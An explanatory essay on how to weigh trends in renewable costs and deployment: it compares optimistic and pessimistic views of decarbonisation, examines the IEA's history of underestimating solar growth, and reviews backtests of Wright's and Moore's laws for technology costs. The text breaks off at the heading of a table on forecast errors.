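# Optimism and pessimism about decarbonisation: how to weigh trends in renewable costs and deployment

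## What optimists and pessimists disagree about

Decarbonisation is the replacement of coal, oil and gas by energy sources and machines that emit little or no carbon dioxide (CO2), the main gas behind global warming. Most plans for it rely on a few technologies: solar panels and wind turbines to make electricity, batteries to store it, and electric vehicles and heat pumps to use it where people now burn fuel. Over a decade, costs fell by 90% for solar power, 70% for onshore wind and more than 90% for batteries, according to *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%*, a short online note from Our World in Data.

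Energy-related CO2 emissions have risen even as renewables have become cheaper and more widely deployed. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries, reports in *Context and scenario design* that these emissions grew from 25 billion tonnes in 2000 to 38 billion in 2024. Optimists and pessimists accept both trends but disagree about what one can infer from the growth of renewables about future emissions.

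People on both sides often treat three claims as one: that clean technologies will keep getting cheaper, that the world will keep deploying them faster, and that emissions will therefore fall fast enough to hold warming within some tolerable limit. Evidence for one claim is not by itself evidence for the next. Cheap solar panels still need building permits, loans and grid connections, so falling costs don't determine how fast they are installed. CO2 emissions can also reach a new high in a record year for solar if energy demand grows enough, as happened in 2024. According to the IEA, renewable power broke its deployment record that year and met more than 70% of the growth in electricity demand, while the use of coal, oil and gas each rose and emissions reached a new high.

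### Hannah Ritchie's optimism and the reply to it

In two books, Hannah Ritchie, a researcher at the University of Oxford and deputy editor of Our World in Data, uses data to argue for optimism. *Not the End of the World* (2024) covers seven environmental problems, including climate change. *Clearing the Air* (2025) covers only climate, with subjects including renewables, nuclear power, heat pumps, minerals and carbon capture, according to Our World in Data's *Hannah Ritchie's new book on tackling climate change is out now* (2025).

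Ritchie looks at rates of change where others look at snapshots. An earlier essay, Vox's *We need the right kind of climate optimism*, gives the example of electric cars, which made up 2.5% of new cars sold worldwide in 2019, 4% in 2020 and just under 10% in 2021. In any single year, the technology would have looked marginal. A more recent forecast supports the example. In its *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition that promotes net-zero emissions, expects electric models to make up more than a quarter of new car sales in 2026.

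In the same essay, Ritchie concedes that global emissions are still rising, but asks readers to watch the "inputs", such as the growth of low-carbon energy, and cites the IEA's expectation that these will soon make emissions peak and decline. This inference also requires low-carbon energy to grow by more units of energy than total demand does. If it doesn't, fossil fuel use can keep rising even when low-carbon energy grows at a high percentage rate.

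Ritchie does not think success is assured. "By no means is that transition inevitable", she says in a Mother Jones interview, *This Data Scientist Sees Progress in the Climate Change Fight* (2025), and the Vox essay treats people who expect things to improve whatever anyone does as a danger. In *Don't Let Climate Fatalism Become a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, adapted from the second book, she declares the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C dead. She expects warming of 2.5 to 3°C by 2100 if governments keep their current policies, and 1.8°C if every country with a net-zero pledge fulfils it. She is optimistic because she thinks falling costs and stronger policies have taken the world off the path to 4 or 5°C, and that people can still keep warming below 2.5°C, a level she calls unacceptable.

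Pessimists mostly accept that solar panels and batteries have become cheap, but argue that electricity is only part of energy use and that steel, cement and long-haul flight have no equally cheap low-carbon alternatives. They also argue that new energy sources replace old ones slowly or only add to them, as the energy scholar Vaclav Smil and the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz conclude from past transitions. On this view, rapid growth in solar power is weak evidence that coal use will fall.

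### What "cheaper" means

A solar farm costs nearly everything up front, while a gas plant needs fuel for every hour it runs. To compare them, analysts use the levelised cost of electricity (LCOE), the average cost of a unit of electricity over a plant's life, with building, financing and running costs included. The form that Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, use for solar and wind is

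LCOE = (investment cost × capital recovery factor + yearly running cost) ÷ yearly output

Investment cost is everything the owner spends before the plant starts up, per kilowatt (kW) of capacity. The capital recovery factor is the share of that cost the plant must earn each year to repay its investors with a return. This share depends on how long the plant lasts and on the cost of capital, which is the interest and profit that lenders and shareholders require.

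If a solar farm costs 1,000 dollars per kW and the recovery factor is 8%, each kW must bring in 80 dollars a year for the investors. Running costs of 1% of the investment add 10 dollars a year. If each kW produces 1.2 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, the electricity costs 90 dollars divided by 1.2 MWh, or 75 dollars per MWh.

If the same farm were in a country where investors want higher returns, so that the recovery factor is 12%, the yearly bill would be 120 plus 10 dollars. The electricity would cost about 108 dollars per MWh, 44% more than at a recovery factor of 8%, even with the same panels and sunshine. For a plant that lasts 25 years, the standard annuity formula shows that a recovery factor of 8% corresponds to a cost of capital of a little over 6%, and a factor of 12% to about 11%. Gaps of that size are common. Baumgärtner and Farmer give 5 to 20% as the typical range of recovery factors,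 with the higher values in less developed countries.

Their data also show that panels now account for a small share of a solar farm's cost. Modules cost about 260 dollars per kW in 2023. If a manufacturer gave them away, the farm in the example would cost 740 dollars per kW, and at a recovery factor of 12% its electricity would still cost about 80 dollars per MWh, more than electricity from the farm with full-price panels and cheap finance. So charts of panel prices, which optimists like to cite, are an incomplete guide to the price of solar power. Recovery factors fell by about 1% a year in most countries between the 1990s and 2020 as interest rates declined, but the sharp rise in rates since 2022 broke that trend.

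The levelised cost of electricity (LCOE) treats a MWh at noon in June as equal to a MWh on a winter evening, and it leaves out the cost of the storage that a grid with a lot of solar and wind needs.

The expectation that costs will keep falling rests mainly on learning curves, which describe the regular decline in a technology's cost as the world makes more of it. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of installed capacity, an example of what engineers call Wright's law. Cheaper panels sell better, and the added production lowers costs further. A forecast of lower costs therefore usually includes an unstated forecast of continued installation, and each doubling requires twice as much new capacity as the last.

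### What "faster" means

Reports of record installations nearly always count capacity, the most power that a plant can deliver, in watts. But replacing coal takes generation, the electricity that a plant produces over time, in watt-hours. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the typical output of solar plants at 10 to 25% of what they would produce running at full capacity all year, and that of onshore wind at 25 to 45%. At 15%, a gigawatt (GW, a million kW) of solar panels produces about 1.3 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh) a year, while a gigawatt of wind turbines at 35% produces about 3.1 TWh. Adding up gigawatts across technologies therefore overstates solar's share of the electricity produced.

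Governments have set one of their main goals in terms of capacity. At the COP28 climate summit in 2023, they agreed to triple the world's renewable capacity to 11,000 GW by 2030. The Energy Transitions Commission calculates that the world is on course to fall about 900 GW short. The target counts a gigawatt of wind and a gigawatt of solar equally, although the choice between them would make a large difference to how much electricity countries get.

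The distinction can also make bad news look worse than it is. China is still building coal plants, which many observers take as proof that its transition is a sham. In the Mother Jones interview, Ritchie argues that what matters is how much coal China burns. A country can own more coal plants but run each of them less, as a backup for hours without sun or wind, and Ritchie thinks China is moving that way. The argument is sound, but whether it holds for China has to be checked against the amount of coal the country burns.

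Much depends on whether annual solar installations keep rising or hold steady at a high level. The world installed about 540 GW of solar capacity in 2024, according to an IEA figure that Ritchie quotes in *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?*, an article in the newsletter Sustainability by Numbers. At the 1.2 MWh per kW of the example above, that capacity produces about 650 TWh a year. World electricity demand grew by roughly 600 TWh in 2025, according to BloombergNEF estimates that the Energy Transitions Commission reproduces. Installing 540 GW every year would therefore let solar alone keep up with demand growth of that size, but it would not replace much existing fossil power. This rough sum leaves out new wind, hydropower and nuclear plants, which would add to the supply.

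Optimists and pessimists both expect growth in solar and wind to slow, but when it will slow is an open question. New technologies tend to spread along an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off at a saturation level. During the steep part, nobody can confidently estimate that level from the data. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind kept growing exponentially at current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth must slow before then. Ritchie agrees that the solar curve "probably doesn't have many" doublings left, and adds that other low- and middle-income countries are too small to make up for a slowdown in China.

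### What "fast enough" means

People also confuse electricity with energy as a whole. Electricity is only one form of energy, and most cars, ships, furnaces and boilers still burn fuel directly. In 2025 clean sources met most of the 3% growth in electricity demand, but the Energy Transitions Commission estimates that clean electricity covered only about 40% of the growth in all energy demand, and CO2 emissions rose by 0.4%. Even the most ambitious plans do not include full electrification. In the IEA's 2021 net-zero pathway, described in its *Fuels old and new*, electricity makes up less than half of final energy use in 2050.

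Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the yearly account by an international group of scientists, projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, and that solar and wind power and electric vehicles will meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand. But part of the fall comes from a projected 1.9% drop in emissions from oil, which the scientists regard as a likely short-term response to the war in Iran and the disruption of oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Total emissions could also still rise, since Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives the range of the estimate as a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%.

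Even if emissions had clearly levelled off, optimists and pessimists could still disagree, because CO2 accumulates in the air. Ten more years at the 2026 level would add about 380 billion tonnes. Whether emissions are falling "fast enough" depends on the temperature limit, and people who argue about it often don't name one. Someone who means 1.5°C can call a trend a failure when someone who means "well below 3°C" calls it a success. The Energy Transitions Commission reports that solar, batteries and electric vehicles keep beating expectations, but it also puts the world on course for about 2.5°C of warming.

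### Scenarios and forecasts

Figures like that last one come from models, and readers often misunderstand what the models are for. Forecasters say what they think is likely to happen, while modellers building a scenario work out what would follow from stated assumptions, whether or not they think those assumptions are likely. The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*, probably the most quoted publication in the field, consists of scenarios. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) sets out the three main ones.

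For its Current Policies Scenario, the International Energy Agency counts only policies firmly in place (as of August 2026 in the latest edition), assumes that time-limited ones will expire on schedule, and takes a cautious view of how quickly new technologies spread. For the Stated Policies Scenario, it adds concrete proposals and official strategies not yet in law, assumes that governments will renew expiring policies, and allows new technologies to spread faster. It does not assume in either scenario that countries will reach aspirational goals such as those of the Paris Agreement. For the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario, the modellers start with the result, an energy sector with no net CO2 emissions by 2050, and look for a path to it. Such a path has become harder to find. In the current version, warming peaks just below 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for several decades, and the return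 below 1.5°C by 2100 depends partly on removing CO2 from the air with methods that nobody has proved at large scale. Under present policies, the 2026 outlook projects warming of at least 2.4°C, as Evans (2026) reports in *IEA* for the website Carbon Brief.

The IEA insists that none of its scenarios is a forecast, but newspapers often report them as forecasts. The agency dropped its Current Policies Scenario in 2020 and brought it back in 2025, with oil and gas demand still growing in 2050. This was followed by headlines such as Scientific American's *IEA Now Predicts Oil and Gas Demand Will Rise beyond 2030*. Ritchie described the assumptions behind that result in Sustainability by Numbers. In the scenario, solar installations stay at about 540 GW a year until 2035, after a tenfold rise between 2015 and 2024, and the electric share of new car sales stops growing everywhere except in China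 and the European Union.

Ritchie finds the car assumption implausible and the solar one too pessimistic, though open to reasonable debate. The National Center for Energy Analytics, an American think tank sceptical of a fast transition, takes nearly the opposite view. Its paper *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* welcomes the revived scenario as a "more realistic baseline" and complains that earlier outlooks rested on aspirations and promises. Calling the outlook a scenario doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides want to know which assumptions are believable. They disagree about whether, if governments do nothing further, drivers and power companies will keep buying electric cars and solar panels because they are cheaper, or will stop at roughly the level that existing policies support.

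## The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts since 2000

The IEA makes assumptions about solar power in every *World Energy Outlook*, so its older assumptions can be compared with what happened. For most of the past two decades, it projected far less solar capacity than the world went on to build. Optimists cite this record as a reason to think today's projections are also too low. *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth* (Hannam, 2026) presents a chart from a new book on the agency's consistent underestimates.

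But past errors predict future ones only if their cause persists. If the agency's forecasts were wrong because of an input it has since corrected, its record is a poor guide to how accurate its forecasts for the next decade will be.

### Projections and outcomes

In its 2015 forecast, the IEA expected the world to have 1,405 GW of solar capacity in 2050 under the policies of the time. The world already had 1,610 GW by 2023, according to Evans and Viisainen (2024) in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*. In its 2024 forecast, the agency expected more than 16,000 GW in 2050, about 30% more than it had expected a year earlier.

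The table converts these totals into yearly averages. The figure for 2018 comes from *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, and the figures for 2025 come from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The outcomes for 2024 and 2025 are the agency's own counts. It put additions in 2025 at 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

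| Edition and scenario | Projected additions (GW a year) | Actual additions (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, New Policies | about 34 (average, 2010–2050) | about 120 (average, 2010–2023) |
| 2018, New Policies | about 100 (to 2040) | 605 in 2025 |
| 2023, Stated Policies | about 400 (average, 2023–2050) | 540 in 2024 |
| 2024, Stated Policies | about 530 (average, 2023–2050) | 605 in 2025 |
| 2025, Current Policies | about 540 (to 2035) | 605 in 2025 |
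| 2025, Stated Policies | about 650 (to 2035) | 605 in 2025 |

The New Policies Scenario was the forerunner of today's Stated Policies Scenario. The averages for the 2015, 2023 and 2024 editions are net of retirements. Many of today's panels will wear out before 2050, so the agency must have expected somewhat higher gross installations. Replacements could account for much of the difference in the 2024 edition, but they matter little for the 2015 edition, where the gap is more than threefold.

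Critics often claim that in the 2000 edition of its World Energy Outlook, the agency expected only 18 GW of solar by 2020. People who repeat the figure rarely name the scenario, and some confuse total capacity with the amount added in one year. The world already had about 40 GW by 2010, so the projection was far too low if it meant total capacity, but much bolder for its time if it meant yearly additions. The figure is weak evidence without its scenario and unit, and critics can make their case against the agency without it.

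### Hoekstra's chart

Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, made the pattern famous with a chart that he updated for several years. A steeply climbing line shows how much solar capacity the world added each year. The agency's projections, one for each edition, branch off from that line, and nearly all of them run flat. Koomey explains that the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations, but then projected that annual additions would stay roughly constant.

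A flat line on this chart means that total capacity grows by the same amount each year. In the 2018 edition, adding 100 GW a year for 22 years would have raised capacity from roughly 500 GW to about 2,700 GW in 2040. Global solar capacity passed 3,000 GW early in 2026, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

Koomey finds the flat line hard to reconcile with Wright's law. Growth from 500 to 2,700 GW is about 2.4 doublings, which would make panels 40 to 50% cheaper at Koomey's figure of 20 to 25% per doubling. The 2018 projection therefore implied that buyers would buy no more panels per year than before, even as the price fell by almost half over two decades.

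That could happen if grids could not absorb more midday power, but the world had not reached that limit, whatever it is, when the agency's forecast lines went flat. Solar was a small source of electricity in 2018, and even after its output more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, it supplied only a little over 8% of the world's electricity.

### Why the projections were too low

The IEA's defence is that its scenarios are not forecasts. Evans and Viisainen report that, in the 2024 edition, the agency said it designs them to inform governments, not to predict what governments will do. On this view, if the agency models the effects of existing policies and governments then adopt stronger ones, the extra solar capacity does not make the scenario wrong.

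The defence is logically sound, and it probably explains part of the gap in the 2015 edition, which the agency published just before the Paris Agreement. But scenarios that assume stronger policies provide a test of it. The 2017 and 2018 editions included a Sustainable Development Scenario, in which governments act much more aggressively. According to Koomey, yearly solar installations in that scenario were about twice as high by 2040 as under New Policies, or around 200 GW in the 2018 edition. The world passed 200 GW in 2022, eighteen years early and without the policies that the scenario assumed. A study summarised in pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* examined outlooks since 1993 and also found that even the most progressive scenarios greatly underestimated solar power.

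Koomey also objects, asking why policies that had produced rapid growth for ten years would produce none from the next year onwards. One possible answer is that a government that auctions contracts for 10 GW a year will get about 10 GW a year for as long as the auctions continue, so constant policy can mean constant installations. This is true only while developers depend on the contracts. By 2021 many no longer did, at least in China, where the agency found more solar and wind projects going ahead without subsidies than it had expected. Evans (2021) reports in *'Exceptional new normal'* that the agency raised its forecast for China by 45%.

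Outdated cost assumptions are a better-documented cause. *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?* (Evans, 2016) cites Christian Breyer, a professor of solar economy in Finland, who says that the agency's investment costs were 20 to 30% too high. Tim Buckley, then at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, adds that the agency expected the cost of solar installations to fall by 4% a year, while he expected 5 to 10%. Over five years, an annual fall of 4% would reduce the cost of a solar farm by 18%, and an annual fall of 10% would reduce it by 41%.

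In its 2020 outlook, the agency also revised its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar farms, which significantly raised its projections. These assumptions matter because the return that investors require can change the price of solar electricity by almost half. The agency's projections remained too low after the correction. Its 2023 outlook projected average net growth of about 400 GW a year, but the world installed 540 GW in the following year.

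Koomey also suspects that the agency's modellers capped the share of electricity that solar and wind could supply, to represent the difficulty of running a grid on them. Such caps were common. Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory examined how the US government's main energy model treated wind power and, as he recalls, found three layers of limits that held wind back even under a high carbon tax. That was a different model, so the explanation remains a suspicion for the IEA. It also fits the chart poorly, because a cap on solar's share should slow growth after decades of expansion, but the agency's lines went flat in their first year or two.

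Institutional caution is harder to measure, but the direction of the errors is evidence of it. An unbiased forecaster should be too high about as often as too low, and outsiders shouldn't be able to predict whether its next revision will be up or down. In 2016 Buckley predicted that the agency would have to raise its renewables forecast again the following year. By 2021 the agency had repeatedly raised its expectations for wind and solar over a decade. It may have had a reason to err on the low side. Its members founded it in the 1970s to protect their oil supplies, and they might invest too little in other sources if it overestimated solar power.

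High cost assumptions probably explain some of the shortfall in the projections, and new policies probably explain some of the rest, but neither explains all of it. The flat shape of the projections most needs explaining, because it appeared year after year while the inputs changed. It also appeared in the agency's market reports, where the defence that scenarios are not forecasts does not apply.

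### The five-year market forecasts

Besides the outlook, the IEA publishes an annual renewables market report, in which it forecasts installations for the next five or six years. These forecasts reflect what the agency expects to happen, including what it expects governments to do.

In its 2013 report, the agency expected the world to add 132 GW of renewables of all kinds in 2016. Two years later it lowered this forecast to 124 GW. After the world added a record 153 GW in 2015, the agency raised its 2016 forecast to 148 GW and predicted 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. It still expected annual installations to fall, although they had grown every year for a decade. Breyer told Evans that the forecast decline was not believable.

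The agency had started to hedge by then. In 2016 it forecast 825 GW of new renewable capacity from 2016 to 2021, but also published an "accelerated case" of 1,061 GW, which it thought possible if governments improved grids, policies and access to finance. When asked, Paolo Frankl, the head of its renewables division, said flat growth was not the only possibility.

Even the accelerated case was too low. The world added 280 GW in 2020, 45% more than the year before, so it added about 193 GW in 2019. If 2021 only matched 2020, and each year from 2016 to 2018 only matched the 153 GW of 2015, the total from 2016 to 2021 would be about 1,210 GW, 47% more than the main forecast and 14% more than the accelerated case.

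The agency's short-term forecasts have also been too low. In May 2021 it raised its forecast of wind and solar growth for that year to more than 25% above its main forecast from the previous November, and above the accelerated case it had published at the same time. The new forecast was almost 40% higher than the one from May 2020. The pandemic partly explains the low May 2020 figure, because the agency had expected disruptions to construction to last much longer than they did.

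The market forecasts were therefore more accurate than the scenarios, with errors of tens of per cent instead of several hundred. Much of the difference arose because the forecasts covered five years instead of twenty-five and included hydropower and wind, which grew more slowly than solar. The agency's analysts made the same kind of mistake in both publications.

### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

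In an unusual move, the agency lowered its forecast in October 2025. *Renewables 2025* put new renewable capacity between 2025 and 2030 at 4,600 GW, 248 GW (5%) below the previous year's forecast. Solar accounted for more than 70% of the cut, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*.

Some news outlets reported a much larger reduction. RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts* reports a cut of 900 GW, from 5,500 to 4,600 GW. But the older figure also included 2024, when the world added nearly 700 GW of renewables. Without that year, the two forecasts differ by roughly the 5% that the agency reported.

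The cut reflected policy changes in the United States and China. The agency reduced its forecast for American solar by almost 40%, or 140 GW, because the United States was ending its tax credits early and restricting permits on federal land. It took 129 GW of renewables off its forecast for China, where auctions were replacing fixed prices for renewable power and making projects less profitable, according to IEA's *Renewable electricity*. But it raised its forecasts for India by almost 10% and for the Middle East and North Africa by 23%.

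PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030* reports that the agency forecast 3,546 GW of new solar over the six years. The agency expected installations to reach nearly 600 GW in 2025, drop to a little over 500 GW in 2026, and not pass 600 GW until 2029. The 2025 forecast was accurate, but most of the year had passed when the agency made it. The 2026 forecast already looks low, since other forecasters expect more than 600 GW.

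A month later, the agency brought back the Current Policies Scenario in its 2025 outlook. Evans reports that this followed months of pressure from the Trump administration, and that the US provides 14% of the agency's budget. When journalists asked whether this pressure was the reason, the agency's director, Fatih Birol, said the agency received "suggestions, critiques and pushes from everywhere", according to Solar Daily.

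This scenario again projected flat annual solar additions, and actual additions were already 65 GW higher in the year it was published. But pv magazine explains that this time the agency gave a physical reason, that grids struggle to absorb more solar power. This reason can be checked against what happens on grids.

*Renewables 2026*, published in November 2026, contains almost the same solar forecast as the year before. According to Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, the agency expects 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031, including 2,000 GW in large solar farms and 1,500 GW on rooftops and other small sites. That is about 600 GW a year, the same as in 2025, so the agency is again forecasting flat solar additions after a record year.

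The forecast allows for growth to move between countries. China's share of new renewable capacity falls from over 60% in 2025 to an average of 53%, and developing economies outside China add as much as all advanced economies together, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA forecasts almost 4,800 GW of renewable capacity additions through 2031* (2026). Birol now names energy security, not concern for the environment, as the main reason countries build renewables. According to the report, advanced renewable and storage projects waiting for a grid connection grew by 60% in a year, to 3,000 GW, which supports the agency's caution.

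The *World Energy Outlook 2026* came out later in November. The agency believes the Hormuz crisis is speeding up electrification because imported fuel now looks riskier. Yet Evans reports that it left its main scenarios much as they were in 2025. It examined a stronger response to the crisis in a separate case, in which oil and gas decline more steeply.

### Whether solar growth is slowing

Estimates of how much solar capacity the world added in 2025 range from the agency's 605 GW to the 664 GW of SolarPower Europe, an industry association. Such figures can be confusing partly because people measure capacity in different ways. Panels produce direct current, and an inverter turns it into alternating current for the grid. Developers usually install more panel capacity than inverter capacity, so a solar farm's capacity is larger when measured in direct current. SolarPower Europe counts 382 GW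 of new solar in China in 2025, while S&P Global Energy counts about 287 GW in alternating-current terms.

By any of these measures, 2025 was a record year, but growth has slowed sharply. According to SolarPower Europe, yearly additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. In absolute terms, they rose by 143 GW in 2024 and only 69 GW in 2025. The United States installed 43 GW in 2025, almost 14% less than in 2024, while installations in the European Union rose from 64 to 69 GW, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

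Most forecasters expect annual solar installations to fall in 2026 for the first time in more than two decades. SolarPower Europe's central estimate is 612 GW, 8% less than in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead*. The research firm BloombergNEF expects a slight fall, from 655 to 649 GW, and S&P expects a fall of less than 10%, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Set For 1st Annual Decline In 2026*.

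China accounts for all of the expected decline. SolarPower Europe forecasts that annual installations there will fall by 24%, or about 92 GW, while the world total falls by only 52 GW. Installations in the rest of the world would therefore grow by 14%, from about 282 to 322 GW. This is also a forecast, but it implies that solar is still spreading.

The Chinese drop is also partly due to timing. Projects that started up before June 2025 could keep the old fixed prices, so developers rushed to install some panels that they would otherwise have installed in 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *Why China's solar boom is slowing down*, China added 45 GW in April 2025 and 93 GW in May, then only 14 GW in June.

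Solar output is holding up better than installations. According to Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026), the agency expects solar generation to rise by about 600 TWh in 2026, roughly as much as in 2025. Such steady growth is expected when annual installations level off. Electricity demand is forecast to rise by 3.6%, or about 1,000 TWh, in 2026, so the added solar generation would cover around 60% of the increase.

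### Who came closer, and why

Greenpeace, the environmental campaign group, often gets credit for the most accurate long-range solar projections of the 2000s, but it probably did not have a better method. It built its scenarios to show how the world could abandon fossil fuels, and in them coal use and emissions also soon fell. Because Greenpeace was optimistic about every part of the energy system, it was bound to be right about whichever part did best.

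The agency's critics in 2016 have a stronger claim to skill because they gave a reason that others could check. Breyer and Buckley argued that costs were falling faster than the agency assumed and that demand would rise as a result. BloombergNEF saw investment in renewables drop that year but judged that falling costs would outweigh the drop, because each dollar bought more capacity. Installations kept growing, as they had predicted.

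Still, during the boom, anyone who extended the trend would have forecast more accurately than the agency, whatever their reasons. That method has done badly since. On SolarPower Europe's data, a forecaster who assumed each year that solar additions would grow at the previous year's rate would have predicted about 836 GW for 2024 and 785 GW for 2025, which is 241 and 121 GW too high. A forecaster who assumed no growth would have been 143 and 69 GW too low. The no-growth assumption, for which critics mocked the agency, was therefore more accurate in both years. It will probably be more accurate again in 2026, since most forecasts for that year are below the 2025 level.

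Two or three years are too few to show which rule is better, and they include an exceptional surge in China. A fairer test would apply each method to data from many past dates, and some recent forecasters have beaten the agency in such backtests. Evans acknowledged in 2016 that flat growth might eventually prove right. If solar additions have now levelled off, they have done so at about six times what the agency projected in 2018.

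## Cost curves tested on past technologies

Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Oxford have run thousands of backtests on the costs of dozens of technologies, from transistors to beer. In each test they applied a simple forecasting rule to the data up to some past year and compared its predictions with later costs. The results are some of the best evidence on whether a technology that has been getting cheaper will keep getting cheaper, and on how large the forecast errors are likely to be.

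### Wright's law and Moore's law

Theodore Wright proposed the law that bears his name in 1936, after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, write it as

cost ∝ z^(−α)

where z is cumulative production, the total number ever built, and α (alpha) is a constant that differs between technologies. Doubling z multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is

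learning rate = 1 − 2^(−α)

An α of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%. The product's cost falls to 80% of its starting level after one doubling of cumulative production, 64% after two, and 51% after three.

Most published learning rates lie between 5% and 40%. But many technologies do not get cheaper, and fuels and minerals have an α close to zero. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that, adjusted for inflation, coal costs about the same as it did in 1890. The cost of solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars.

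Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The version for costs is

cost after t years = cost today × e^(−μt)

where μ (mu) is the yearly rate of decline. Production does not appear in this formula, so costs fall at the same rate however much anyone builds.

The two laws give the same forecast if cumulative production grows exponentially. If it grows at a rate r, then z is proportional to e^(rt), and Wright's law becomes

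cost after t years = cost today × e^(−αrt)

This is Moore's law with μ = αr, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Solar panels fit the equation closely. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates an α of 0.38 (a learning rate of 23%) and an r of 0.32 (cumulative production doubling about every 2.2 years). Their product is 0.12, and the price did fall at a rate of 0.12, or about 11% a year.

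The forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law diverge when growth slows. If the world installed 600 GW of solar panels a year for the next 20 years, extending the flat rate that the IEA expects until 2031, the cumulative total would grow from about 3,000 GW to 15,000 GW, or 2.3 doublings. Panels would become 46% cheaper under Wright's law with a learning rate of 23%, and 91% cheaper under Moore's law at the past rate of cost decline.

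The gap is smaller if installations keep growing, but more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity will cost about 8 dollars per MWh in 2050 under Moore's law. Under Wright's law, they forecast 12 to 15 dollars in scenarios where the world decarbonises and growth eventually slows. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

### Three backtests

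Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules for predicting costs on the cost and production records of 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Each record covered 10 to 39 years. At successive points in each record, they fitted each rule to the earlier data and predicted the later costs. Two of the rules were Wright's law and Moore's law. A third was Wright's law with a one-year lag, and a fourth made cost depend on annual production, to represent economies of scale. Of the other two, one combined Wright's law with annual production and the other combined it with Moore's law.

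Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. The annual-production rule did worse over short periods, and the rule combining annual and cumulative production did worse over long ones. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed combining Wright's and Moore's laws. That combination fitted past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. This is typical of overfitting, in which a rule with too many adjustable numbers fits random variation in the data.

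Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, and beer and aluminium were among the easiest technologies to forecast. In all cases forecasts were worse the further ahead they were made. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 0.025 for each additional year.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They tested only Moore's law, because they wanted to know whether a forecaster could predict the size of the errors. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each using six years of cost data.

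Lafond and colleagues then compared the two laws on 51 of these technologies. Wright's law did slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where they had few forecasts to compare. When one law overestimated the cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. The Wright's law forecasts also used the actual production figures for the years being predicted, which no real forecaster has. Its slight lead is therefore little reason to prefer it for an ordinary forecast.

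The tests could not separate the laws because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Cumulative production grew even more smoothly than annual production, since one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. To find out whether costs follow production or time, researchers need technologies whose production stopped, started or levelled off, and Nagy and colleagues did not have enough of them. The backtests therefore provide little evidence of how costs behave when growth slows, as it may now be doing for solar power.

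### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y this year = y last year − μ + n

The drift, μ, is the steady yearly decline, and n is a random shock of typical size K. Shocks last, so if a shortage of silicon raises the price of panels this year, next year's decline starts from the higher price. A forecaster using a random walk therefore starts from the latest price and subtracts the average yearly decline over the past m years, rather than expecting the price to return to a fitted trend line.

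This forecast can go wrong in two ways. First, new shocks accumulate. The variance of t independent shocks added together is K² × t. Second, the forecaster's estimate of the drift is slightly off, because it is an average of m noisy yearly changes. Its variance is K²/m, and since the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, it adds K² × t²/m to the variance after t years. The total variance is

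K² × A, where A = t + t²/m

For a forecast 10 years ahead from 30 years of data, A is 10 + 100/30, or 13.3. With yearly noise of 0.15, about the figure for solar panels, the standard deviation is 0.15 × √13.3, or 0.55. This is on a logarithmic scale, so it corresponds to a factor of e^0.55, or about 1.7. If the drift is 0.10 a year, the central forecast is that panels will cost 37% of today's price in ten years, with about a two-thirds chance of a figure between 21% and 64%.

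The table applies the formula to other cases with the same yearly noise.

| Years ahead | Typical error from 5 years of data | Typical error from 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|
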